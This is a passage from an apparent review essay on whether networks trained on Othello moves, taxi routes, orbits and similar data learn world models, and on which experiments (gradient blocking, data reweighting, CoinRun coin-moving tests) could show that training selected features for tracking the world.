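Both findings can therefore be right. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a network has recovered a world by the sequences it accepts, so a network that has a good map but sometimes gets its position wrong does not count as having recovered the world. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network represents and whether it uses that representation. The same distinction might apply to the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity forced into illegal moves.

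Beckmann and colleagues' explanation may be incomplete. When they strengthened the correct location after every move, the compression score rose from 52.4% to only 69.1%, and success with 75% detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The edit is crude, though, so the remaining failures may have the same cause.

### What different routes reward

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the teleportation test on the shortest-path network. The test worked in more than half of cases for only 14.9% of intersections, compared with 94.0% in the random-walk network. Yet a probe had read the location from the shortest-path network 91% of the time. Either that network makes little use of the location, or it uses the location in a form that averaging doesn't capture.

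The shortest-path network does have a "goal compass", a pair of directions that encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. The random-walk network has one too, and when the researchers removed it, that network reached 23% of distant destinations instead of 94%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. The compass and the intersection features therefore have separate functions. Shortest-path training would plausibly favour the compass, because heading towards the destination is usually a good guess at the next move on a shortest path.

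The random-walk network also represents intersections with the same legal moves along similar directions, so a mistake about location is often harmless. In one training run of a smaller network, features that separated intersections by their legal moves formed before features that separated individual intersections. We would expect this order if the loss first rewards whatever determines the next token. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training may have kept the grouping partly because it limits the damage from mistakes, but they didn't test this claim about selection for. The grouping might instead be left over from early training, in which case its protective effect would be a by-product.

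### Filling in the gaps

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that trained networks similarly tend to group states by their legal next tokens. Its method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a trained network extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. The examples don't determine the answers for other inputs, so the network's answers show which inputs it treats as alike.

For example, a walker on a line of five positions can move left, move right or stay put. The researchers assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 sequences labelled this way, and record its answers for other sequences. They do this 100 times, with new random labels each time. If the network extrapolates from the walker's position, two sequences that end in the same place should get the same answer every time, while sequences that end in different places should often get different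 answers.

A transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, both always predicted legal moves. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. The LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks tended to confuse positions with the same legal moves, such as the three in the middle of the line, where every move is legal.

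The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output whole Othello boards. The predicted boards often had some discs wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves.

A network that scores poorly might still encode the state, though. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the method measures which distinctions a network can most easily use for a new task. For example, a network might encode the walker's position but encode the set of legal moves more prominently.

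### Planets without gravity

The same researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it would extrapolate according to Newton's law, which makes the force between a planet and its sun depend on their masses and the distance between them:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

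They fine-tuned the network to predict the size of this force and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

which doesn't even include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

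The network didn't extrapolate as Newton's law would require. But the formulas summarise the fine-tuned network's predictions, including its errors, so the formulas may not describe anything the network had computed when it predicted orbits. A network can also predict an orbit without using forces. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions decades before Newton by treating their orbits as ellipses.

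*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem in the original network. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting embedding, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. After training, the best linear readout of the embeddings explained only 86% of the variance in the coordinates. Such an inaccurate representation of position would make it hard for the network to compute the distance *r*, and harder still to compute the force.

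They then trained new networks directly on the coordinates, using simpler data with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They varied how many past positions the network could see and used linear probes to look for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse.

| Positions the network could see | Variance explained, force | Variance explained, ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
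| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Some mechanics helps to explain the result. If the time step Δ*t* is small, a planet with acceleration **a** moves according to

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**Δ*t*²

A network needs the acceleration, or something equivalent, to predict a third position from only two. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue it, which gave better predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

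So the features that formed depended on what helped with prediction, given the available inputs. Liu and colleagues count only the force as part of the mechanism that governs the planets, and call fitting an ellipse curve-fitting. But the shape of an orbit is also a fact about the world, so the network that encodes it has learned more than surface statistics, though the structure it learned is of a different kind from the one the force test was designed to detect.

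The 99.9% is also weaker evidence for a force feature than it seems. In the equation, acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe could read it from a network that stores only the two positions it was given and its prediction of the third. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the force.

### Undoing a move

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) varied how much of each training path the network could see, while keeping the world and the paths the same. One of their worlds has 1,024 numbered states and two actions, L and R. Each action leads from every state to exactly one other, in no particular pattern, except that R always undoes L. For example, if L leads from state 2 to state 1, R leads from 1 to 2. The researchers withheld 10% of the transitions for one action from the training data. Each withheld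 transition can be inferred from one in the training data, because the actions undo each other.

In both kinds of training, the network predicted the state after each step of the same two-step paths. For instance, a path might go from state 2 to state 1 by action L, then from 1 to 0 by L again. In *next-state* training, the network is given state 1 before it predicts where the second L leads. In *compositional* training, it is given only the starting state and the two actions, so it has to compute the middle state itself.

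Networks given next-state training got 100% of the training transitions right but only 0.1% to 0.4% of the withheld ones, no better than guessing. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. With compositional training, the largest network got 97.0% of the withheld transitions right in a world of 8,192 states. A smaller network fitted all the training transitions within 1,200 steps but didn't get half of the withheld ones right until step 16,000.

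A simplified linear network shows why the two kinds of training differ. It represents each state *s* by a vector *xₛ* and each action *a* by a matrix *Mₐ*, and it reads the next state from *UMₐxₛ*. Now choose any invertible matrix *G*, and replace every *Mₐ* with *GMₐ* and *U* with *UG*⁻¹. The one-step predictions stay the same:

(*UG*⁻¹)(*GMₐ*)*xₛ* = *UMₐxₛ*

Next-state training therefore puts no pressure on the network to represent a state in the same way when it predicts that state as when it receives it as input. In compositional training, the second action *b* has to work on the output of the first, and *G* no longer cancels:

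(*UG*⁻¹)(*GM_b*)(*GMₐ*)*xₛ* = *UM_bGMₐxₛ*

This encourages the network to use one format for both purposes, so that *Mₐxₛ* is the vector for the state to which *a* leads. Going out by L and back by R must then return each starting vector to itself. If there are enough different starting vectors, this is possible only if

*M_R M_L* = *I*

so R undoes L everywhere, including in the withheld transitions.

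Every transition in the training data obeys the rule, but a network can do just as well on the next-state loss by storing each transition separately, so training on that loss can't select for the rule. The compositional loss rewards a shared format, and the network learns the rule along with it. Training still didn't select for correct predictions of the withheld transitions, because none of them appeared in the training paths. The network gets them right as a by-product of a format that helped with other transitions.

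This weakness may not apply to all next-token prediction. In next-state training, the tokens include the states. The Othello, UCI chess and taxi networks instead receive moves and have to infer the states in between, which is closer to compositional training. This may be one reason the random-walk taxi network formed a usable map.

The way a text presents facts can make a similar difference in language models. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on articles about family and other relations. Some articles named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), and others didn't ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). The models then answered questions about combined relations, such as who someone's grandparent is. They averaged 81% after training on articles that left out the middle person and 0% after training on articles that included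 them.

Compositional training has limits too. It didn't teach networks that repeating the same action a fixed number of times returns to the start. In worlds where the order of two actions makes no difference, networks got 95% of withheld transitions right when these followed directly from the training data. Accuracy fell to 49% when networks first had to infer another withheld transition, and to 15% with one more step. Training on longer paths improved these figures.

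### Theorems about capable agents

A network may need a coherent model of its world only if it has to do more than predict. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about agents that pursue goals.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the current state and reach any state from any other. The agent chooses actions to achieve a given goal, which can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

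Let *P* be the probability that a particular action leads from one particular state to another. Someone who can only set the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if *P* is 0.3 and the agent does as well as possible on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.065. The bound shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or can handle longer goals.

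The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the agent has to try the transition 100 times. It first takes action *a* to bet that the transition will happen at most *k* times, or action *b* to bet that it will happen more than *k* times. If the transition's probability *P* is 0.3, a competent agent will choose *a* when *k* is well above 30 and *b* when *k* is well below 30. The value of *k* at which its choice switches, divided by 100, is an estimate of *P*. If an agent does well on all such bets, its choices can be used to estimate the transition probabilities of its world.

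This result is stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that certain controllers must have a deterministic policy, and such a policy could choose the same action in every state.

However, the world model in the new theorem is in the agent's policy, in the sense that one can infer the transition probabilities from the agent's choices across many goals. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for instance to plan. If training selects for success at these goals, there will also be selection of information about the world's transitions, but the theorem leaves open whether any internal feature was selected for carrying that information.

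Next-token predictors needn't satisfy the premises. An Othello network receives no goals. The taxi networks receive a destination, but reaching it is a single subgoal, and the theorem gives no useful bound when *n* is 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals about only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Next-token training similarly concerns only the next step, although the comparison is loose because a predictor outputs probabilities and doesn't choose actions to bring about a result.

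A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. These agents still pursue goals with several steps.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems recover the world model by comparing an agent's policies for different tasks. It instead studies what the agent's memory must contain, which is closer to the question of which features a network needs. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closest to the case of a predictor. It proves that if an agent does well on average at predicting the results of actions, its memory must distinguish situations that call for clearly different bets, provided that such bets make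 up enough of the tasks. A network trained to predict next tokens is trained only on the bets in its training data. For the shortest-path taxi network, these never included finding the way back from a wrong turn.

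## Which experiments could show that a feature was selected for tracking the world?

Researchers make three kinds of claim about features like the Othello network's disc detector. The weakest is that a probe can decode the state from the activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses the encoded state to make its predictions. The strongest is that training kept the feature because it tracks the state. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of "world model". The weak sense requires only that the state is decodable, while the strong sense also requires the world model to be coherent, causally used and able to generalise. Neither sense covers why training produced the world model.

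A state can be decodable even if nothing uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, you could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with that information. Similarly, some chess networks trained together with a probe encoded the board perfectly, but an adversary could force them into errors just as often.

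A system can also use something that wasn't selected for that use. Doctors listen to heartbeats to find faulty valves, but evolution didn't select hearts for the noise they make. Similarly, modular-addition networks with frozen random embeddings could learn to use circles that training didn't help produce or keep.

### Testing for information and use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

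A probe that works on new inputs is enough to show information. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the probe's average loss sets a minimum for the information they share:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss

For example, if a disc is equally often black and white, its colour has an entropy of 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the colour.

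To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher edits the activations so that probes become less certain about that property, leaves other information alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a network continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two should move towards 50% each. If the network instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has probably damaged something else.

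Both parts of such an edit are difficult. First, the property has to become less readable to every plausible probe, because the network might use a copy that one probe misses. Singh and colleagues looked for spare copies of the Othello board by deleting the directions that a linear probe had used and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so they concluded that the layer contains only one linear copy. But 33% is oddly low, because always guessing each square's most common state gives about 62%. Unless the researchers weighted the three possible states equally, the new probe may just have trained badly.

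Second, the edit must not affect other properties. Harding suggests training probes for those properties too, and comparing the edit's effect on them with that of a random edit of the same size. If two properties were correlated in the training data, it may be impossible to change one without changing the other. Harding allows that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the network represents.

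The test for misrepresentation uses the network's mistakes. Suppose a network misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the encoded part of speech to "noun" makes the network more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the researcher was right. In a similar test on the Manhattan taxi network, strengthening its representation of the taxi's correct location made its routes more reliable.

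*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls this criterion redundant, given the paper's own requirements of accuracy and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own.

Harding's test has another weakness for questions about selection. Suppose a feature tracks a surrogate that doesn't match the true state on some input. Changing the feature to match the true state will improve the output, so by this test the feature had misrepresented the state, even though it had tracked the surrogate correctly. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the feature is for, which is what we wanted to find out.

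Harding also lets the researcher stipulate the task. Harding's three criteria fit Shea's theory, in which learning can give a system its task, but a researcher can apply all three to a finished network without knowing how it was trained.

### From present use to past selection

For Millière and Buckner, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while everything else stays fixed. In an activation intervention, *X* is the encoded state and *Y* is the network's output. In a claim about selection, *X* is whether tracking the state lowered the loss during training and *Y* is whether the feature formed or survived, and editing a finished network changes neither.

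Present use can still be good evidence of past selection, especially if removing the feature raises the training loss on the training data. Weight decay makes the connection tighter. Suppose training adds a penalty of ½λ*w*² for each weight *w*, and continues until the weights stop changing. The slope of the loss must then exactly balance the penalty:

∂*L*/∂*w* = −λ*w*

If we now shrink *w* by a small fraction ε, the loss changes by about

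ελ*w*²

This is positive unless *w* is zero, so every weight that remains helps lower the loss and would decay if it stopped doing so. A weight's present use explains why it is still there, whatever made it grow originally.

In practice, training often stops before the weights settle. The argument is also about weights rather than features, and a useless feature can persist because a useful one depends on the same weights. Present use is much weaker evidence of selection if the researcher tests the network on a new task, or on inputs unlike any in training, such as Othello boards that no game can reach. A feature may also have helped early in training and become redundant later. Editing the finished network would miss that contribution, so it would help to repeat the edit on versions saved during training.

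### What relying on a surrogate costs

A training intervention tests selection more directly, because the researcher can change how much the network gains by tracking the state. For example, suppose the next token is a hidden state *s*, which is equally often 0 or 1. The network can compute *s* from the earlier tokens, but one of those tokens, *m*, is a surrogate that is easier to use and matches *s* with probability *p*.

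A network that relies on *m* does best by giving probability *p* to the value of *m*. Its average loss in bits is then

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A network that tracks *s* has a loss of zero, so *H*(*p*) is also the gain from tracking *s* instead of *m*.

| How often the surrogate matches (*p*) | Gain from tracking *s* (bits per example) | Gain per mismatch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
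| 1 | 0 | no mismatches |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.141 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |

At *p* = 1, a feature that tracks *s* and one that copies *m* lower the loss equally. Training may still produce the feature that tracks *s*, perhaps because of the architecture or the starting weights, but it can't have selected that feature for tracking *s* rather than copying *m*.

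This leads to a dose-response prediction. If training selects for tracking *s*, a feature that does so should form sooner or more reliably as *p* falls from 1 to 0.5. The first few mismatches should matter most, because the slope of the gain is

d*H*/d*p* = log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)

which has no limit as *p* approaches 1. Below 0.5 the prediction reverses. At *p* = 0 the token *m* is always wrong, so "the opposite of *m*" is a perfect surrogate and tracking *s* gains nothing again. If the feature kept getting stronger all the way to *p* = 0, the gain in loss couldn't be the explanation.

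Tracking *s* may also carry a penalty, for example because it needs larger weights. If that penalty is equivalent to 0.05 bits per example, tracking *s* has a net benefit only when *m* is wrong more than about 0.6% of the time. Rare mismatches can take a very long time to affect the weights, as in the network with two inputs. If no feature for *s* forms at *p* = 0.999, the network may just need more training.

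The experiments on truth directions roughly fit this pattern, because the direction formed more slowly when false sequences were rarer and never formed without them.

### Moving the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that saw only the screen's pixels and whose only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin.

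When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. An agent that runs to the right will still hit some coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The paper estimates that this exceeds the rate expected of an agent that ignores coins by only 3.63%, and suggests that the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain even that excess.

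Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and raising that percentage made them more likely still.

The incentive to follow the coin was very small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in about half of the random levels, it loses only about 1% of the available reward when 2% of levels are random. The formula for *H*(*p*) doesn't apply here, because the lost reward is proportional to the number of missed coins. But the effect is in the predicted direction, and it suggests that following the coin isn't hard to learn once doing so increases reward.

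Varied training levels don't seem to be enough on their own. The game generates a new layout for each level, but agents trained on many layouts still ignored the coin if it had always been at the end of the level. Variation helped when it separated the coin from the end. This is good evidence that training then selected for going to the coin rather than just going right, but the experiment tested only behaviour, not the features responsible for it.

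How much separation an agent needs seems to depend on the task. In another game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go there and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. But when *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Going to the corner of the maze still brings the mouse close to the cheese, so relying on location may have lost it little reward.

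In a third experiment, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape always went together, like the colour and size of Sober's balls. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The test shows that the agent mostly follows colour, but training did not reward colour over shape. The preference must have come from something else, such as the design of the network or which property was easier to learn.

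Two parts of the same agent can learn different surrogates. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times. The actor had learned "go right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", although both trained on the same levels and the same reward. A claim about selection therefore needs to specify which part of the network it concerns.

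### Blocking the gradient from later tokens

Researchers can also block part of the gradient without changing the data. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) did this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* to study features that help with later predictions. Such a feature might form through pre-caching, because it improves later predictions, or it might form because it helps with the next token and happens to be useful later as well, which they call the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis. In Sober's terms, pre-caching involves selection for future usefulness, while the breadcrumbs hypothesis involves only selection of it.

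To separate the two, they treat the network as if it had its own copy of the weights, θ*ᵢ*, at each position *i*. If ℓ*ⱼ* is the loss at position *j*, the full gradient is

Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* ≥ *ᵢ* ∂ℓ*ⱼ*/∂θ*ᵢ*

The terms with *j* > *i* reward the network for computing something now that will help later. "Myopic" training removes these terms, so a network can still read what it computed earlier but gets no reward for preparing it.

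Wu, Morris and Levine tested this on a task where preparation should help. At each position *n* the network receives a random number *xₙ* and a bit *zₙ*, which is 1 with probability *p*. If the bit is 0, the right answer is just *xₙ*. If it is 1, the answer is

sin(10*xₙ*₋₁) + sin(10*xₙ*₋₂) + … + sin(10*xₙ*₋₁₀)

The value sin(10*xₙ*) is never needed at position *n*, but it may be needed at the next ten positions. The table shows the loss divided by *p*, as a percentage of 1.26, the score of a network that always answers zero.

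| How often the sum is needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 7.6% | 87% |
| 10% of the time | 1.3% | 77% |
| 30% of the time | 0.2% | 82% |
| Always | 0.6% | 100% |

After ordinary training, a probe could read sin(10*xₙ*) at position *n*, even when *p* was 0.01, which meant that about 90% of the values were never needed. Myopic training removed only the reward for later use, and the myopic networks did badly at every *p*. This is strong evidence that ordinary training kept the feature because of its later use.

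The result was different for ordinary language, where a GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't look back at earlier tokens reached 5.33. Most of what helps later predictions therefore seems to form even when training doesn't reward that help. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

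Rofin and colleagues combined myopic training with separate weights for the early and late parts of each sequence, so that what the network learned for late tokens couldn't change how it processed early ones. In one toy task, a sequence starts with ten random tokens and continues with whichever token was most common among them. Tracking the most common token doesn't help to predict the random part. In that part, probes read this feature less reliably with both restrictions in place than with either one removed.

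The researchers attribute the board features in their Othello results mainly to weights shared between positions. They measured 16 central squares at every fourth move. The results come from one training run of a six-layer network, so the confidence intervals don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the network again.

Exactly what a researcher blocks also matters. In small networks trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap than in GPT-2, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Part of the reason may be that their method also prevents later predictions from training how the network reads earlier tokens through attention, which the earlier method allowed. Probes for grammatical features did about equally well in both kinds of network, so those features seem to form because they help predict the next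 word.

Gradient blocking can show which predictions a feature was kept for, but it can't show whether the feature was kept for tracking the state or a surrogate that always agrees with the state. The two are equally useful for later predictions, so blocking the gradient has the same effect in either case.

### Reweighting the training data

Retraining a network for every change to the data is expensive. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead estimate how one part of a network would respond to a small change in its training data. Suppose a fraction *h* of the data comes from a new source, such as computer code. They start from the trained network, sample many slightly different settings of its weights, and favour settings with a low loss. The *susceptibility* of a part *C* is

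χ = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*)

where φ is how much the loss rises when only the weights in *C* vary, and Δ*L* is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. In effect, they nudge the weights in one part of the network and see whether the changes that hurt its overall predictions also hurt its predictions on the new data.

They tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The susceptibilities separated the heads of the "induction circuit" from the others. This circuit continues repeated sequences, so if "the cat" appeared earlier, it predicts "cat" the next time "the" appears.

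Susceptibilities bear more directly on selection than activation edits do, because they concern how weights depend on data. But they describe small changes around the finished network, not the training that produced it. To draw conclusions about selection from them, we must also assume that the low-loss weights near the network are some guide to where training would have gone.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) checked this by retraining the model. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit, then multiplied those tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With higher weights they formed sooner, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three such heads, compared with one or two normally. This dose-response result shows that training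 keeps the circuit for its effect on these predictions, but it doesn't show whether the circuit was selected for tracking repeated sequences or something that always accompanies them.

Their next experiment is a warning about such results. Networks had to decide whether strings of brackets were properly nested. The training data left out strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". Checking the nesting and just comparing the number of opening and closing brackets therefore both gave the right answer on every training example. Wang and Murfet added strings on which the two rules still agree, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. They then tested the networks on the strings they had left out, where a network that checks nesting scores 1 and one that compares the counts scores 0.

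| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra strings that are nested except for two closing brackets at the end | 0.004 |
| With extra strings that have almost equal numbers of each bracket | 0.497 |

In all three data sets, counting gives exactly the same answers as checking the nesting, so checking the nesting never had any advantage over counting. The data still had a large effect on which rule the networks learned.

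Wang and Murfet explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics. After *n* examples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + λ ln *n*

Here *L* is the average loss and λ measures how precisely a solution's weights must be set. When two solutions have the same loss, the theory favours the one that needs less precise weights. The extra strings were meant to change λ for one rule or the other. Measurements confirmed this for the first set of strings. The second set was meant to make counting harder, but instead made nesting easier. The claim that ordinary training follows the Bayesian theory is also still a hypothesis.

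We can apply the same formula to the example with *s* and *m*. Tracking *s* wins if

*nH*(*p*) > (λ*ₛ* − λ*ₘ*) ln *n*

with *H*(*p*) now in natural units. With a million examples and *p* = 0.98, the left side is about 98,000 and ln *n* is about 14. Tracking *s* would therefore win unless its λ were about 7,000 higher. If *p* = 1, the left side is zero and only λ matters.

Data can affect which feature forms by changing how much a feature lowers the loss or how easily a network can implement it. Only the first effect counts as selection for tracking the state rather than the surrogate. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher should also make a similar change to the data that doesn't alter the agreement between the state and the surrogate. If the feature changes just as much, mismatches between the two weren't the reason for the original change.

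Both susceptibility studies used language and brackets, but a similar experiment could use Othello. It could start with a surrogate such as "the disc on C5 belongs to whoever placed it", which is true until an opponent flips the disc. A researcher could generate sets of legal games that differ in how often this surrogate is wrong, train a network on each set, and test whether the C5 feature tracks the disc's current owner or the player who placed it. A control could vary the number of flips on distant squares.

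### When the moves determine the board

No choice of training data can separate the board from every surrogate. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a deterministic process, in which the board after *t* moves is a function of those moves. If *X* is the list of moves and *B* is the board, then

*B* = *g*(*X*)

Let *G* be the set of all legal lists of moves that leave a black disc on D5. "D5 is black" and "the list is in *G*" are then true in exactly the same games. Removing openings, adding rare positions or reweighting the examples can't make one true without the other, so *p* is always 1 and the gain is always *H*(1) = 0.

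Starting each game from a random position doesn't usefully break the link between the tokens and the board. If the network isn't told the position, the same moves can lead to different boards, but the network receives the same tokens and has the same activations in both games, so no feature could track the difference. At best, a feature could track how likely each board is. If an extra token reveals the starting position, the tokens determine the board again. Mixing games with different rules leads to the same choice between telling the network the rules and hiding them.

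Experiments can rule out surrogates, which are patterns that are easier to compute than the board but disagree with it in some legal games. One example is "the disc belongs to whoever placed it". For each surrogate, a researcher can calculate how often it is wrong in the training data, change that rate, and see whether the feature changes as predicted. Ruling out one surrogate leaves others that are wrong less often. These require more and more of the information that determines the board, so they save the network less and less computation.

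## Is the selected function about the world or about the tokens?

Suppose training did favour a feature because it tracks the disc on D5. In every legal game of Othello, D5 is black exactly when the list of moves belongs to *G*, the set of lists that leave a black disc there. So we can describe the feature's function in two ways. On the *board reading*, it is to track the disc, and on the *token reading*, it is to track whether the list belongs to *G*.

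The two readings give the same account of what the feature does in every legal game and of what happens when a researcher edits it, but they differ on when the feature is wrong. Suppose two people play on a real board, and Black opens on C5 but forgets to turn the disc on D5. The transcript records only "C5", so the network's feature will indicate a black disc on D5. The feature is wrong on the board reading, because the disc is still white, but right on the token reading, because the list of moves belongs to *G*.

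### The case for the board

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that networks trained only on text can have internal states about things outside text. On their account, such a state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

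Coelho Mollo and Millière are most confident about chatbots that companies have fine-tuned to be accurate, because success then depends on how the world is. The Othello network had no such fine-tuning, but in a 2026 post for the Brains Blog they argue "more tentatively" that predicting text can sometimes be enough, most plausibly in domains with strict rules. A network trained to predict legal moves may develop states that track the board because they help it predict the next move.

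In a 2025 revision of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière develop the argument further by distinguishing a network's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it serves by doing so. They argue that text can express each state of the world in many ways, so encoding the state takes fewer parameters than memorising the expressions. In Othello, for example, the move lists C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board. There are 56 legal lists of three moves but only 54 resulting boards, and the gap widens as the game goes on. A network that encodes the board can learn the legal next moves once for each board instead of separately for each list.

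This is a good explanation of why a network would treat the lists in *G* alike, but it doesn't favour the board reading. A network that computes whether a list belongs to *G* without memorising the members saves just as many parameters.

The word "ultimate" is also a little misleading here. A frog snaps at a fly in order to eat it, but only a loss and a small change to the weights follow the Othello network's prediction. Tracking the disc is a means to predicting the token, so the disc is in the middle of the chain that leads to success, rather than at its end. The board reading could still be right, since a frog can track flies as a means to eating and still represent flies.

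Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that training is enough like selection to satisfy teleosemantic theories. On their account, the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss. They use the Othello network to illustrate how activations can carry information and affect behaviour, but they doubt it shows much about models of physical processes, because the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language" that makes some moves grammatical and others not. Their definition of function also leaves open whether the selected function is about the world or the tokens, because a feature that tracks *G* lowers the loss exactly as much as one that tracks the disc.

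### The case for the tokens

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies teleosemantics to large language models and reaches the opposite conclusion. It holds that features formed in pre-training represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. The paper doesn't treat this as a failure, arguing that a system can be competent about the world, at least as far as understanding goes, without having states directed at the world.

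How far this applies to Othello depends on what counts as a co-occurrence statistic. If the term covers only which tokens tend to appear together, it describes the Othello network badly, since the network coped with an opening missing from its training data. If it covers any pattern in the tokens, however complicated, *G* is a co-occurrence statistic too. The claim would then be true of the Othello network whatever researchers found inside it, because every fact about the board corresponds to some pattern in the moves.

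The point about human beliefs seems stronger. When people rate a chatbot's answers for accuracy, they reward the answers they believe. If the raters share a false belief, training favours answers that repeat it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would presumably reply that the norm is still accuracy, and that a badly applied norm can give a state its function. The issue doesn't arise with Othello, at least for random games, because a program chose the moves and nobody's opinion about the board affected them.

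In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Cojocariu replies directly to Coelho Mollo and Millière. He accepts that training involves selection but asks what it selects *against*. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so its mistakes have consequences in the same world that the detector tracks. A language model only has to produce suitable text. On this view, the model's connection to the world derives from the people who wrote the text and rated the answers.

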